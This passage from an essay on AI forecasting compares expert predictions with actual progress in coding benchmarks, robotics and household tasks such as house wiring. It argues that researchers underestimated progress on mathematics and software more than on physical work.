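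Programming shows the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a hard coding test to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. The median forecast in the institute's newer survey may also prove too slow. It has AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030. In April 2026, AI could achieve that success rate on tasks of 1.5 hours. If that task length doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

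Forecasts about physical work have more often been too early than too late. Several companies promised driverless cars for about 2020, Musk's dates for Optimus have slipped, and even Brooks found his own forecasts too optimistic. However, robots completed most of Benjie Holson's first household tasks sooner than he expected.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because different people made the two kinds of forecast. Company leaders have more reason than academics to promise early dates, and they do it for software too. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single person within about a year, which was too early. Forecasts about logic haven't always been too late, either. Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast for human-level problem-solving was far too early.

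The 2023 survey avoids this problem because its forecasts for both kinds of task came from the same population of researchers. Theorems took about 3 years instead of the forecast 22. If the researchers had overestimated the 17-year wait for house wiring by the same factor, a robot would have been able to do it by early 2026 (17 × 3/22 ≈ 2.3 years). No company has shown a robot that comes close. The researchers' error was therefore probably larger for mathematics than for wiring, even though the wiring forecast doesn't come due until 2040.

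If the researchers are right about wiring, machines will master it about 14 years after the other task, although the researchers had expected wiring to come first. Wiring could still come sooner than they forecast, since AI Impacts reports that one year of progress led researchers to bring forward their forecast for the automation of their own job by 25 years.
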